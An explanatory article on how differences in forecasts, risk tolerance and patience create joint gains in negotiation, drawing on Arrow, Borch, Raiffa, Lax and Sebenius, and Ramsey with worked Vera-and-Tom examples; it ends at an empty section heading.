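# Differences in beliefs, risk attitudes and time preferences as sources of joint gain

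## What parties trade when they differ in beliefs, caution or patience

Parties to a negotiation often differ in what they expect to happen, how much risk they will bear, and how long they will wait for their money. Economists and negotiation theorists treat these differences as sources of value because they allow trades that leave each side better off by its own estimate. A seller who expects a business to grow and a buyer who doubts it can agree on a price that rises with sales. A farmer who fears drought can pay an insurer to take on the risk, and an heir who needs cash now can sell a future income to someone willing to wait. The theory behind such trades comes from the economics of uncertainty, which took its modern form in the 1950s. Negotiation scholars adopted it around 1980.

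### Basic terms

A joint gain is an outcome that each party prefers, in its own judgment, to the deal or situation used for comparison. If an owner values a bicycle at $100 and a buyer values it at $160, a sale at $130 leaves each of them $30 better off than no sale. A Pareto improvement requires only that at least one party gains and nobody loses. Selling the bicycle for exactly $100 qualifies, since the buyer gains $60 and the owner is no worse off. Economists call an arrangement efficient when no Pareto improvement on it is possible.

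Negotiators usually compare a proposed deal with no deal. A party's walk-away value, or reservation price, is the worst terms it would accept before turning to its best alternative. If a neighbour offers the owner $120 for the bicycle, her walk-away value rises from $100 to $120, and the range of prices that suit both sides shrinks to between $120 and $160.

Utility is a number that stands for how much a person values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If a person's utility is the square root of the dollars she ends up with, an even chance of $100 or nothing gives her an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A certain $25 gives her the same utility, so $25 is the gamble's certainty equivalent. The gamble pays $50 on average, so she would accept up to $25 less than that to avoid the uncertainty. This willingness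 is called risk aversion. A risk-neutral person would value the gamble at $50.

Discounting weights a payoff by how soon it arrives, much as probability weights it by how likely it is. A person with a discount rate of 10% a year values $110 a year from now the same as $100 today.

### Money in one state and at one date as a separate good

A single idea connects beliefs, caution and patience. The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced it in a paper he read in Paris in 1952, later published in English as *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing* (1964). He described a good by the circumstances in which its owner receives it as well as by its physical kind. In an example from Safra's *Contingent Commodities* (2018), an umbrella on a rainy day is a different good from the same umbrella at the same place and date in dry weather. Debreu's *Economics under uncertainty*, reprinted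 in 1983, defines a commodity fully by its physical characteristics, its date and place of delivery, and an outside event on which delivery depends. With goods defined this way, the ordinary theory of exchange applies to uncertainty without any change of form.

Arrow showed that people can allocate risk efficiently without contracting in advance for every commodity, such as umbrellas, in every state of the world, meaning each complete way that things could turn out. He imagined one elementary security for each state, which pays $1 if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. People trade these securities first, then spend the money on commodities once the state is known. With 10 states and 100 commodities, a separate market for every commodity in every state would require 1,000 markets. Arrow's arrangement needs 110, 10 for securities and 100 for commodities, and can reach any efficient allocation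 of risk that the larger set could. More elaborate contracts are bundles of the elementary securities. An insurance policy that pays $1,000 after a fire is equivalent to 1,000 securities for each state in which there is a fire, and $1 in cash is equivalent to one security for every state.

Dollars in different states and at different dates then trade as apples and bananas do. If one person would give two apples for a banana and another would part with a banana for one apple, any rate in between suits both. What a person would give up for one more dollar in a particular state and at a particular date is proportional to a product of three numbers:

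discount factor for the date × probability of the state × marginal utility of a dollar there

Marginal utility is the extra utility that one more dollar brings, and it is high in states where the person is poor. A dollar promised in a given state adds to a person's expected utility the probability they assign to that state times their marginal utility in it. HET Website's *Equilibrium with State-Contingent Markets* shows, for two people, two states and no dates, that some exchange benefits both people unless the ratio of these products between the two states is the same for each of them.

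When two people disagree about how likely an event is, both can expect to gain by trading a claim that depends on it. Suppose Vera puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60%, Tom puts it at 40%, and neither minds risk when the sums are small. A claim that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents to Vera and 40 cents to Tom. If Tom sells it to her for 50 cents, each expects to gain 10 cents.

Now suppose Vera and Tom agree about the weather but differ in caution. Both think a wet season and a dry one are equally likely. Vera is a farmer who will have $100 if the season is wet and $25 if it is dry. Her utility is the square root of her money, so an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her in a dry season as in a wet one, and she would give up nearly $2 in a wet season to receive $1 in a dry one. Tom is risk-neutral, so he values an extra dollar equally in either season. Both are better off if she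 agrees to pay him $1.50 if the season is wet and he agrees to pay her $1 if it is dry.

Two equally cautious farmers can also gain by insuring each other if one does badly in wet years and the other in dry years, because marginal utility depends on a person's holdings as well as their temperament.

Suppose Vera is more patient than Tom, so she discounts at 5% a year and he discounts at 25%. A guaranteed dollar next year is worth about 95 cents today to her and 80 cents to him. She can buy that dollar from him for 88 cents, in effect lending him money.

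In all these cases, the difference creates a range of terms that both parties would accept, and they still have to agree on one. Tom would like to sell his claim on rain for 59 cents, and Vera would like to buy it for 41.

### How the idea entered negotiation theory

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, applied this reasoning to negotiation in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). David Lax and James Sebenius built on his approach in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), which has a chapter on where joint gains come from. They trace the first systematic study of differences in deal design to that chapter and to Sebenius's work of 1980 and 1984. The field that developed around these books is called negotiation analysis. Sebenius's *Negotiation Analysis* (1992) describes a central concern of the field as the tension between cooperative moves that create value and competitive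 moves that claim it.

In *Dealcrafting*, Lax and Sebenius (2002) urged negotiators to understand the benefit of differences, since combining complementary ones may be very profitable. This went against the common advice to look for shared interests. Sebenius wrote in *Six Habits of Merely Effective Negotiators* that "while common ground helps, differences drive deals." In an article adapted from their book *3-D Negotiation* (2006), Lax and Sebenius recommend a "differences inventory" and consider it at least as important as the search for common ground.

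Their best-known illustration, the negotiation between Egypt and Israel over the Sinai, involves a difference in priorities. No boundary line satisfied both governments, but Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty, so a demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag gave each what it valued most. The same article applies this logic to differences in forecasts, attitudes to risk and patience. An optimistic seller takes part of the price later, if the company performs; the bolder party insures the more cautious one; and the impatient party takes most of the early money while the patient one takes a larger total. The evidence consists of cases, which show that such deals exist and can rescue a failing negotiation, but not that differences matter as much as common interests in negotiations generally.

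Raiffa's *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003) says that "differences beget joint gains" and describes a negotiation in which no fixed price suits both sides. Because the parties differ in their probabilities, risk attitudes and discount factors, they can instead agree on a contingent contract, one whose payments depend on an event that is uncertain when they sign. In another example, George, an oil prospector, has the right to drill at a site, and Lloyd, a speculator, might share the venture. Raiffa considers five possible outcomes, in which the venture loses $70,000, loses $20,000, or earns $30,000, $80,000 or $200,000. The two men must decide how to split each outcome, so a full agreement consists of ten numbers, five for each man, and each pair must add up to the total for its outcome.

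Under one possible split, George values his uncertain share the same as a certain $5,000, and Lloyd values his the same as a certain $13,000. Other splits of the same five totals raise both figures. This gain comes only from changing how the two divide the total in each state, since the oil, the drilling and the totals stay the same. But it can be hard to find. If George will not sign for less than a certainty equivalent of $15,000, acceptable splits still exist, but they leave Lloyd little, and Raiffa warns that the two may never find one.

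George and Lloyd assign different probabilities to the five states but agree on what the venture earns in each. Raiffa points out that assuming this agreement does not limit the analysis. If George thought the venture would earn $30,000 in a certain state and Lloyd thought $50,000, that state could be split into two, one for each amount. George would give the $50,000 state zero probability, and Lloyd would give the $30,000 state zero probability. Any disagreement about amounts can therefore be restated as a disagreement about probabilities, which the parties can trade on.

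### What open markets leave for a private deal

George needs Lloyd because he has few alternatives. His money is tied up in other risky ventures, and his poor credit rating makes it hard to borrow from the bank. A prospector who could borrow freely and insure against a dry hole at the market price would have much less reason to bargain with a speculator.

The loan between Vera and Tom shows why. Suppose both can borrow and lend as much as they like at 8%, so that a dollar next year costs about 93 cents today. Tom will no longer sell Vera a future dollar for 88 cents, because he can get about 93 in the market. Vera would have paid up to 95, but now has no reason to pay more than the market price. Tom borrows in the market and Vera lends, each until one more dollar next year is worth about 93 cents today to them. Since they then value an additional future dollar equally, a private loan offers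 them nothing except perhaps a saving in fees, even though they began with very different degrees of patience. The same is true of insurance, and of a bet on rain if an exchange already lists one.

The argument holds only if both parties face the same terms. If a bank charges Tom 20% on a loan and pays Vera 3% on her deposits, a loan from Vera to Tom at 10% helps them both.

Arrow proved that competitive markets in contingent claims can deliver any efficient sharing of risk. He first thought this guarantee depended on traders being risk-averse, but later called that misleading for an economy of many small consumers. The result also requires that the markets exist, and most of them do not. Debreu conceded that nobody observes markets for the goods he had defined, and Townsend noted in *On the Optimality of Forward Markets* that many writers had remarked on how few contingent claims people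 actively trade. No exchange offers insurance against one contractor's delays or one start-up's poor sales, so private contracts can add the most for events like these.

Outside markets also determine the parties' walk-away values. Raiffa observes that drivers hardly haggle over collision insurance because a structured market sets the price, but that the owner of an oil tanker bound for dangerous waters may have some leverage with insurers.

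### Tastes and beliefs

The drawback of treating every difference as a difference in the value of contingent goods is that it obscures why people trade. Debreu's theory uses only each person's ranking of bundles of goods and makes no reference to probability, which he considered an advantage. Its formulas therefore do not distinguish a trade based on opposite forecasts from one based on different degrees of patience. Arrow's standard of efficiency likewise accepts each person's own probabilities as they stand.

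But caution and patience are tastes. Tom's preference for money now may be imprudent, and he may regret it, but no fact could show it to be false, whereas a belief about rain can be wrong. Vera puts the chance of rain at 60% and Tom puts it at 40%, so they cannot both be right. If *p* is the correct probability, Vera's expected gain from buying the claim at 50 cents is *p* − 0.50, and Tom's is 0.50 − *p*. These always add up to zero, although each trader counted on 10 cents. Such a trade is a bet, meaning that it depends on an uncertain event and only moves wealth between the parties. With Vera's drought insurance, by contrast, she and Tom both expect to gain even though they use the same probability.

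In ordinary contracts, the danger is usually that one party knows more than the other. The Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* gives the example of a remodeller who promises to finish a room in two months and a customer who doubts it. They can agree on a 5% bonus for finishing on time and a 5% penalty for delay, which lets them "live with" their differences, as Lawrence Susskind of MIT puts it. Guhan Subramanian of Harvard warns that the doubting customer may be the misinformed one and overpay through the bonus. On a $40,000 job, that mistake costs $2,000. The clause may still have been worth signing if it sped up the work or if the customer would otherwise have hired nobody. Economists have devised formal tests to distinguish real gains of this kind from apparent ones.

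Many agreements combine risk sharing with a bet on differing beliefs. In Raiffa's example, George is short of cash, so he shifts most of the $70,000 loss from a dry hole to Lloyd, who can bear it more easily. The two could also bet, because they disagree about the probabilities. George gives the $200,000 strike a 10% chance and the $20,000 loss a 13% chance, while Lloyd's figures are 5% and 20%. Suppose George gives up 50 cents if the small loss occurs for each extra dollar he receives if the big strike occurs. Leaving caution aside, George expects to gain 3.5 cents by his own figures, and Lloyd expects to gain 5 cents by his. If they agreed on the probabilities, any expected gain for one would be an equal expected loss for the other.

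## Sharing a risk between a cautious and a bold party

In the drought example, Vera and the risk-neutral Tom can both keep gaining from trade until her income is the same in either season. Her uncertain income of $100 or $25 averages $62.50, but she values it the same as a certain $56.25. Both therefore gain if Tom takes the crop money and guarantees her an amount between $56.25 and $62.50.

Tom should take the whole risk only because he does not mind it. If he were somewhat cautious, as most people and companies that take on other people's risks are, the best contract would leave part of the risk with Vera.

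### Borch's condition

The general rule comes from the study of reinsurance, in which insurance companies pass parts of their risks to one another. *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (Borch, 1962) examined how these companies could distribute risk efficiently. If the parties hold the same beliefs, an efficient distribution requires the ratio of their marginal utilities to be the same in every state.

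Suppose an extra dollar would add 6 units to Vera's utility and 4 to Tom's in a dry season, but 3 units to each in a wet one. The ratio of her marginal utility to his is then 1.5 in a dry season and 1 in a wet one. If Tom promises Vera $1 in a dry season in return for $1.50 in a wet one, she gains 6 units in a dry season and loses 4.5 in a wet one, while he loses 4 and gains 4.5. Since the seasons are equally likely, both gain on average. Trades like this bring the two ratios closer. Once the ratios are equal, no price for a further trade would benefit both.

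Probabilities drop out of the condition because the parties agree on them. If they disagreed, the efficient contract would include an extra term that works like a side bet.

Under Borch's condition, each party's final amount in a given state depends only on the total that all the parties have in that state, as Borch showed in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums* (1985). If two farmers pool their harvests efficiently, for example, what each receives depends on the size of the combined harvest, not on whose crop failed. The condition does not determine who gets the better deal, since the common ratio can be high or low.

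### Shares in proportion to risk tolerance

Turning the condition into percentages requires a measure of caution, such as risk tolerance, which is how much risk a party will bear for a given reward. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, repeats a rule of thumb from the decision analyst Ronald Howard: a person's risk tolerance is roughly the largest sum *r* for which they would accept a coin toss to win *r* or lose half of *r*. Someone with a risk tolerance of $20 would just accept a toss to win $20 or lose $10.

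The simplest case is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, under which a person's attitude to a given gamble does not depend on their wealth. The utility of an amount *x* is then −*e*^(−*x*/*t*), where *t* is the person's risk tolerance, and marginal utility is proportional to *e*^(−*x*/*t*).

Let Vera's risk tolerance be $20 and Tom's $60. The ratio of their marginal utilities stays the same only if

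Vera's amount ÷ 20 − Tom's amount ÷ 60

is the same in every state. Whenever Vera receives $1 more, Tom must therefore receive $3 more. Out of every $4 by which the total rises or falls, $1 goes to Vera and $3 to Tom. Her share of the risk is 25%, which is also her share of their combined risk tolerance of $80.

Robert Wilson set out this result in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), a study of groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and divide the proceeds. As Pratt and Zeckhauser restate it in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* (1989), members with CARA utility should divide every risk in the same fixed proportions, after a fixed payment from one to another. The group should then choose among ventures like a single person whose risk tolerance is the sum of the members' tolerances.

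The gain is easiest to see in money. The cost of a risk is the amount a person would give up to be rid of it, and it is approximately

variance ÷ (2 × risk tolerance)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the payoff varies around its average. With CARA utility and a payoff that follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, the formula is exact. Suppose the payoff has a standard deviation of $40, and so a variance of 1,600. Bearing it alone would cost Vera 1,600 ÷ 40 = $40, and it would cost Tom 1,600 ÷ 120 = $13.30.

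| Vera's share | Tom's share | Cost to Vera | Cost to Tom | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $40.00 | $0 | $40.00 |
| 50% | 50% | $10.00 | $3.30 | $13.30 |
| 25% | 75% | $2.50 | $7.50 | $10.00 |
| 0% | 100% | $0 | $13.30 | $13.30 |

Giving Tom the whole risk costs $3.30 more than the best split, and exactly as much as splitting the risk equally, because each party's cost rises with the square of their share. If Tom holds the whole risk and returns 1% of it to Vera, his cost falls by about 27 cents and hers rises by less than half a cent. Each further 1% saves him less and costs her more, until the two amounts are equal when she holds 25%. Tom should keep the whole risk only if he is risk-neutral, which means his risk tolerance is infinite.

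Sharing can also make a venture worthwhile when neither party would take it on alone. If this one earns $12 on average, it is worth −$28 to Vera alone and −$1.30 to Tom alone, but $2 to the two of them if they share it.

Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), a fixed payment between the parties does not change the best split of the risk, so they can settle the percentages before they negotiate the price. Princeton University's lecture notes *Markets and Efficient Risk-Bearing* (2009) include an example with two farmers. The cautious one harvests 30 or 10 units of corn, the bold one harvests 40 or 0, and the bold one has four times the risk tolerance. One efficient contract gives the cautious farmer 20% of the combined harvest plus a fixed 6 units. If the cautious farmer harvests 30 units and the bold one harvests none, the cautious farmer keeps 12 and hands over 18. Each farmer values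 this contract at 10 units more than farming alone. Without the fixed 6 units, the same percentages would still be efficient, but the cautious farmer would gain 4 units and the bold one 16.

When companies negotiate, it is less obvious whose risk tolerance to use. Howard found that top executives typically described a risk tolerance of about a sixth of the book value of the firm's equity. Smith argues that managers acting for shareholders should often be much bolder. A shareholder with a risk tolerance of $50,000 who owns 0.1% of a company bears only a thousandth of its risks, and would want it to act as though its tolerance were $50 million. A manager who buys insurance or sells off a risk may therefore be paying for protection that the shareholders do not need.

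### When fixed percentages are not enough

Fixed percentages are efficient only for certain utility functions. Borch names two classes, one in which all the parties have exponential utility (CARA) and one in which all have power functions with the same exponent, measured from base levels of wealth that may differ between parties. A similar result holds if all have logarithmic utility.

In one of Borch's examples, a person with exponential utility shares a risk with a person who has logarithmic utility. The second person's marginal utility grows without limit as their wealth approaches zero, so no efficient contract leaves them with nothing. The second person shares in moderate losses, but the first bears almost all of an extreme loss. This resembles stop-loss insurance, in which the insurer pays whatever exceeds a set limit.

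The choice of venture can depend on how the parties will divide it. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask whether three oil companies need to agree on a division of costs and revenues before deciding to buy a lease. They do not if they all have CARA utility, because the division then does not affect whether the lease is worth buying. In a group whose members' utility functions do not match in this way, the better of two ventures can depend on whom the division favours. Such a group may even accept a coin toss between two ventures when it would reject each one on its own. One venture might suit the first member's attitude to risk and the other the second's, and the coin toss gives each member a chance of getting the one they prefer.

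Wilson also considered groups whose members disagree about probabilities. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected his main result for such groups by showing that fixed percentages with fixed payments are sufficient for a syndicate to exist, but not always necessary.

### How the shares change with wealth

Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) is convenient, but it implies that a millionaire and a pauper with the same utility function would pay the same amount to avoid a $100 gamble. Under constant relative risk aversion, a person's attitude to gambling a given percentage of their wealth stays the same as they get richer, so they tolerate larger risks in dollars. Their risk tolerance equals their wealth divided by a fixed coefficient of relative risk aversion.

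Bolton and Harris (2013), in *The Dynamics of Optimal Risk Sharing*, apply this to two investors who pool their money in a risky venture. Suppose each puts in $100, and the cautious one has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 6 and the bold one a coefficient of 3. Their risk tolerances are about $17 and $33, so the bold investor should take two-thirds of the gains and losses. If the venture earns $60, the cautious investor has $120 and the bold one $140, and the bold investor's share of the next risk should rise to 70%. If it loses $60, the cautious investor has $80 and the bold one $60, and that share should fall to 60%, because the bold investor can offer less insurance after a loss.

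The gain from sharing in this example is modest. If the yearly return has a standard deviation of 20%, the risk costs the two a total of $18 a year when they invest separately and $16 when they pool. Since both hold the same kind of investment from the start, pooling cancels none of the risk, and the whole gain comes from their different degrees of caution. There would be no gain if their coefficients were equal, even if one were much richer.

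A long relationship changes the best contract further, because a party that takes large risks now may be unable to provide insurance later. A risk-neutral partner who repeatedly provided full insurance would eventually go bankrupt. Bolton and Harris find that if both coefficients are below 2, the bold investor should take less risk than the one-period formula implies, because that investor charges little for bearing risk and the cautious one does better to preserve the cheap insurance. If both coefficients are above 2, as in the example, the bold investor should take somewhat more risk than the formula implies, because that investor charges enough for bearing it that doing so tends to build up the wealth that backs future insurance. When one coefficient is above 2 and the other below, the cautious investor should pass on more risk than the formula implies while relatively poor, and less while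 relatively rich.

A coefficient of 2 lies within the range of published estimates. Bolton and Harris cite an experimental study by Barsky and colleagues with a median of about 7, and a study of household portfolios by Paravisini and colleagues with a median of 1.62. The direction of the correction therefore depends on which investors are involved. Bolton and Harris's model also has only one risky asset, and neither investor spends anything until the venture ends.

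### Effort and private information

The sharing rule assumes that neither party can influence the outcome. If one of them can, insuring that party weakens their incentive to take care, which economists call moral hazard.

Suppose Vera manages the venture with the $40 standard deviation. Extra work that Tom cannot observe would cost her the equivalent of $6 and raise the average payoff by $15. With a 25% share she would receive only $3.75 of the increase, so she would not do the work. She would need a share of at least 40%. At that split the risk costs the pair $11.20 instead of $10, but the work adds $9 after its cost, so both can be better off even though they share the risk less well. The Princeton notes make the same point: a person whose hidden actions matter should bear more risk than the formula implies. However, Smith points to 1979 work by Shavell and by Holmström in which the best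 pay contracts leave risk-averse managers with some of the firm's risk, which can make them too cautious for the owners' liking.

Private information can stop the parties from sharing a risk. Suppose Vera knows whether her venture will earn $140 or $40 on average, while Tom thinks the two equally likely. He would pay at most $60 for a 75% share, which is 75% of the $90 average less the $7.50 that the risk costs him. If the venture is the good kind, Vera needs at least $67.50 to sell, so she keeps it and bears a risk that costs her $40. She would sell at $60 only if the venture is the bad kind. Tom can foresee this, so he will offer no more than $22.50. Economists call this problem adverse selection, because the people most willing to accept an offer are those who know it is bad for the other side.

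Borch avoided this problem by assuming that all the companies agree on the probabilities. He thought this reasonable in reinsurance, where companies trade under a duty of utmost good faith and hide nothing. The assumption is much harder to justify when a founder sells part of a start-up to a stranger.

### How caution affects the bargain

Even when neither party can hide effort or information, they must agree on a price. In Borch's 1962 model, companies that take a market price for risk as given will not in general reach an efficient outcome, so they have to negotiate. A separate market price for money in each state of the world, as in Arrow's scheme, would remove the need to negotiate.

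In negotiation, caution is usually a disadvantage. John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers who follow certain reasonable principles will choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains in utility over no deal. If two risk-neutral people divide $100 this way, each gets $50. If Tom is risk-neutral and Vera's utility is the square root of her money, she gets about $33 and he gets about $67. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under Nash's solution, a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent when the possible agreements involve no risk. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, obtains a similar result from a model in which each side chooses how tough to be. Being tougher brings a larger share but risks the collapse of talks, so the more cautious side settles for less.

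The same effect influences the price of insurance. If Vera owns the venture with the $40 standard deviation, selling Tom 75% of it cuts the total cost of the risk from $40 to $10, a gain of $30. Nash's solution gives her about $13.40 of this and Tom about $16.60. Vera's caution makes the gain larger but reduces her fraction of it. If she were as bold as Tom, they would have only $6.70 to divide, and she would get half.

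Caution can even improve a party's terms when the agreement itself is risky. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that could leave a party worse off than no agreement. A more cautious party needs better terms to sign such a deal. For instance, a person with CARA utility and a risk tolerance of $60 will accept a 50% chance of losing $10 if the other 50% brings a gain of about $12, while someone with a tolerance of $20 needs a gain of about $21.

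Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that a bargainer can be more averse than another to nearly all gambles and still get better terms, provided the exceptions are gambles that include a breakdown in negotiations or a comparably bad outcome. Someone who dislikes ordinary financial swings but has little fear of walking away may therefore be a hard opponent. A person may also want to seem more risk-averse than they are, as in a bargaining model that Osborne published in 1985.

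Laboratory results broadly support the theory, but the effects may be small. Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, ran three experiments whose results fitted both the usual disadvantage of being cautious and the exception for risky agreements. At the stakes they used, caution may have mattered less than focal points, which are divisions that stand out to both sides, such as an equal split.

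*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* reports later experiments on deals in which one party bears the risk by taking whatever remains after the other is paid. These residual claimants could use their exposure to risk to win better terms, but the bolder ones did so more successfully, contrary to the theory. Bargainers also failed more often to reach a deal than when the amount to divide was certain. This seems to be partly because risk gave them competing ideas of a fair division. One can argue for an equal split of the average amount, or for extra pay to the person who might end up with little.

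## Trading money now for money later

Parties with different discount rates can gain by trading money now for money later, even when there is no risk to share. Suppose Tom owns a guaranteed claim to $100 in two years. He discounts at 25% a year, so the claim is worth 100 ÷ 1.25² = $64 to him today. Vera discounts at 5%, so it is worth 100 ÷ 1.05² = $90.70 to her. If Vera buys the claim at any price between those two figures, both are better off. At $77, Tom gains $13 and Vera gains $13.70.

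Negotiators often make this trade through a payment schedule. Suppose Vera and Tom are partners, and a customer owes them $100 today and another $100 in two years. If they split each payment equally, Tom's share is worth $82 to him and Vera's is worth $95.35 to her. If Tom instead takes $88 today, and Vera takes the other $12 and all of the later payment, his share is worth $88 to him and hers is worth $102.70 to her.

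The possible gain depends on the length of the wait. Vera values a dollar due in one year at 15 cents more than Tom does. This gap peaks at about 51 cents for a dollar due in nine years, then shrinks because a very distant dollar is worth little even to Vera.

### What looks like impatience

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, separated two kinds of discounting in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Someone who can borrow and lend freely at 8% has a discount rate for money of 8%, however patient they are. Their discount rate for utility may be quite different. It measures pure impatience, meaning how much less they care about an enjoyment because it comes later.

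Tom could have no pure impatience at all and still value his $100 claim at $64, for any of several reasons.

He may need cash now. Suppose his utility is the square root of his money, and he has $41 to spend today but will have $100 in two years. An extra dollar in two years would add only 64% as much utility as one today. Selling the claim brings him money when he is short of it, as drought insurance does for a farmer.

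Tom may have expensive debts. If he owes money on a credit card at 25% a year, paying off $64 today saves him $100 in two years. Vera can offer him better terms than the card company, and both of them gain. But if the card company charges 25% because many customers like him never repay, a cheap loan to Tom may be a bad deal for Vera.

Tom may doubt that he will be paid. If he thinks the debtor has a 20% chance of failing in each of the two years, he expects to receive $64 on average. Vera, who considers the debtor sound, might buy the claim for $77. That sale is largely a bet on the debtor's solvency. If Vera is the debtor, Tom's doubts make delaying payment expensive for her, and offering him collateral may cost her less than offering a higher price. Some people insist on receiving their side of a bet in advance for a similar reason.

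Finally, he may not expect to live long. If he has a 20% chance of dying each year and no heirs he cares about, he has a 64% chance of being alive to spend the money. Vera can collect even if he dies, so a sale at $77 benefits both of them without either being mistaken. If the claim ends with his life, as many pensions do, she faces the same risk and would pay only about $58, so there is no deal.

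Most of these gains disappear if both parties can borrow and lend on the same terms, say at 8%.

| Why Tom values the claim at $64 | Is there still a gain from a private sale? |
|---|---|
| Pure impatience | No. He can borrow at 8% instead. |
| Need for cash | No, for the same reason. |
| Expensive debts | No. He can replace them with a loan at 8%. |
| Doubt about the debtor | Yes, by each party's own estimate, but the sale is largely a bet. |
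| Short expected life | No, if he can borrow against the claim. |

Much of the gain remains when borrowing and saving rates differ. If a bank again charges Tom 20% and pays Vera 3%, an impatient Tom can borrow $69.44 against the claim, so he will not sell it for less, while Vera will still pay up to $90.70. The gap between his minimum price and her maximum narrows only from about $27 to about $21.

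### Rewarding the impatient party first

People cannot borrow many of the things they trade over time, such as a turn to choose, but in a long relationship they can trade them by deciding who benefits first. In a repeated game, a player's discount factor is the weight they place on the next round relative to the current one. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) showed in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* that two players with different discount factors can reach average payoffs that no fixed mix of outcomes gives.

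For example, in a game from *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2023), two players can coordinate in each round on an outcome that gives 6 points to one of them and 1 to the other, or on the reverse. If they fail to coordinate, both get nothing. Suppose the players are Tom, whose discount factor is 0.3, and Vera, whose discount factor is 0.9. The first two rounds carry 91% of the weight in Tom's average payoff but only 19% in Vera's. They can therefore favour Tom in those rounds and Vera in every later round.

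| Arrangement | Tom's average | Vera's average |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss in every round | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Alternating, Tom first | 4.85 | 3.37 |
| Tom favoured for two rounds, then Vera forever | 5.55 | 5.05 |

The players' averages add up to 7 under any fixed mix of the two outcomes. They add up to 10.6 under the last arrangement, although the points available in each round are the same.

Agranov, Kim and Yariv tested whether people find this trade. They gave each of 204 participants a fixed chance of remaining active after each round, which has the same effect on expected payoffs as a discount factor. Partners could chat before each game. When one player had a 30% chance of continuing and the other had a 90% chance, players followed the predicted pattern in 93% of games, favouring the impatient player at the start, usually for the first two or three rounds. When both had a 90% chance,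 91% of pairs took turns and none made the trade.

Even a small difference in the players' chances, 30% and 40%, helped them coordinate. Only 22% of pairs made the trade, but the less patient player usually went first, which gave the pair a way to settle who should start. Coordination failed less often than when both players had a 30% chance.

### Why the arrangement strains later

Once Tom has enjoyed his good rounds, he has less reason to cooperate. Lehrer and Pauzner found that many plans that look acceptable to both players at the start cannot last without outside enforcement, however patient the players are.

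Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, give an example in which each player can cooperate or refuse. With Tom and Vera as the players, the payoffs in each round are:

| | Tom's payoff | Vera's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| Only Vera cooperates | 9 | 0 |
| Only Tom cooperates | 0 | 7 |
| Neither cooperates | 4 | 2 |

Ideally, Tom would take 9 in the early rounds and Vera would take 7 in all the later ones. If their patience differed enough, he could average nearly 9 and she nearly 7. But Tom would receive nothing in the later rounds, when he could refuse to cooperate and get at least 4 whatever Vera did. Vera can foresee this, so she will not let him take the 9 in the early rounds.

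To last, a plan must give Tom an average of at least 4 a round in the later phase. For example, both could cooperate in eight rounds out of ten, and only Tom in the other two. Vera then averages 5.4 in that phase. If both are patient enough, and Vera is much more patient than Tom, he can still average close to 9 over the whole relationship and she can average close to 5.4, while each would get only 5 if both always cooperated.

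The laboratory game gave players little reason to break their promises. If Tom refuses his 1 point while Vera holds out for her 6, he gets nothing. The impatient player also had only a 9% chance of still being active by the third round. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognise the trade and carry it out, but it provides little evidence about whether they would keep promises that required a large sacrifice.

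A loan contract solves the problem if a court will make the borrower repay. Without enforcement, the impatient side may need to be given new reasons to stay as time passes. *Impatience versus Incentives* (Opp and Zhu, 2015) examines long-term contracts between a principal and an impatient agent, such as an employer and a worker. The best contracts generally alternate between favouring the principal and favouring the agent. An earlier version, *Impatience vs. incentives* (2014), explains that the difference in patience is a reason to favour the principal in the long run, while the need to keep the agent motivated is a reason to favour the agent.

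### The long-run distribution of wealth

If people keep making such trades, wealth moves towards the patient. Ramsey ended his 1928 paper with an economy of families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. A family saves when the interest rate is above its discount rate and runs down its wealth when it is below. He concluded that society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level."

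In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980), Becker confirmed a version of this conjecture for an economy in which nobody can borrow and nothing changes from year to year. The most patient household owns all the capital, and every other household lives on its wages. In an economy of Veras and Toms, the interest rate would settle at Vera's 5%, which is too low for Tom to want to save. Bewley showed in 1982 that if people can borrow freely against their future wages, all but the most patient households consume nothing after some finite time, because their earnings go to their creditors.

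An economy may not always reach Becker's steady state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that it always does if time runs continuously, as in Ramsey's original model. But if time moves in separate periods, as in Becker's, there are counterexamples in which wealth and prices cycle or behave chaotically, and one in which the most patient household repeatedly loses all its capital.

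The conjecture also depends on families never dying out and never changing their discount rates. Ramsey considered another case, in which people start their working lives with nothing and spend all their savings before they die. Patient people then save when young and impatient people borrow, but nobody accumulates wealth across generations. Bouché and Pakhnin found in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that less patient people may also keep some capital when people without wealth continually join the economy.

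These results do not show that the individual trades are mistakes. In Mitra and Sorger's model, the outcome is efficient, meaning the economy could not consume more at one date without consuming less at another. But even an efficient series of trades, each of which Tom prefers when he makes it, can leave him poor.

### A group's combined discount rate

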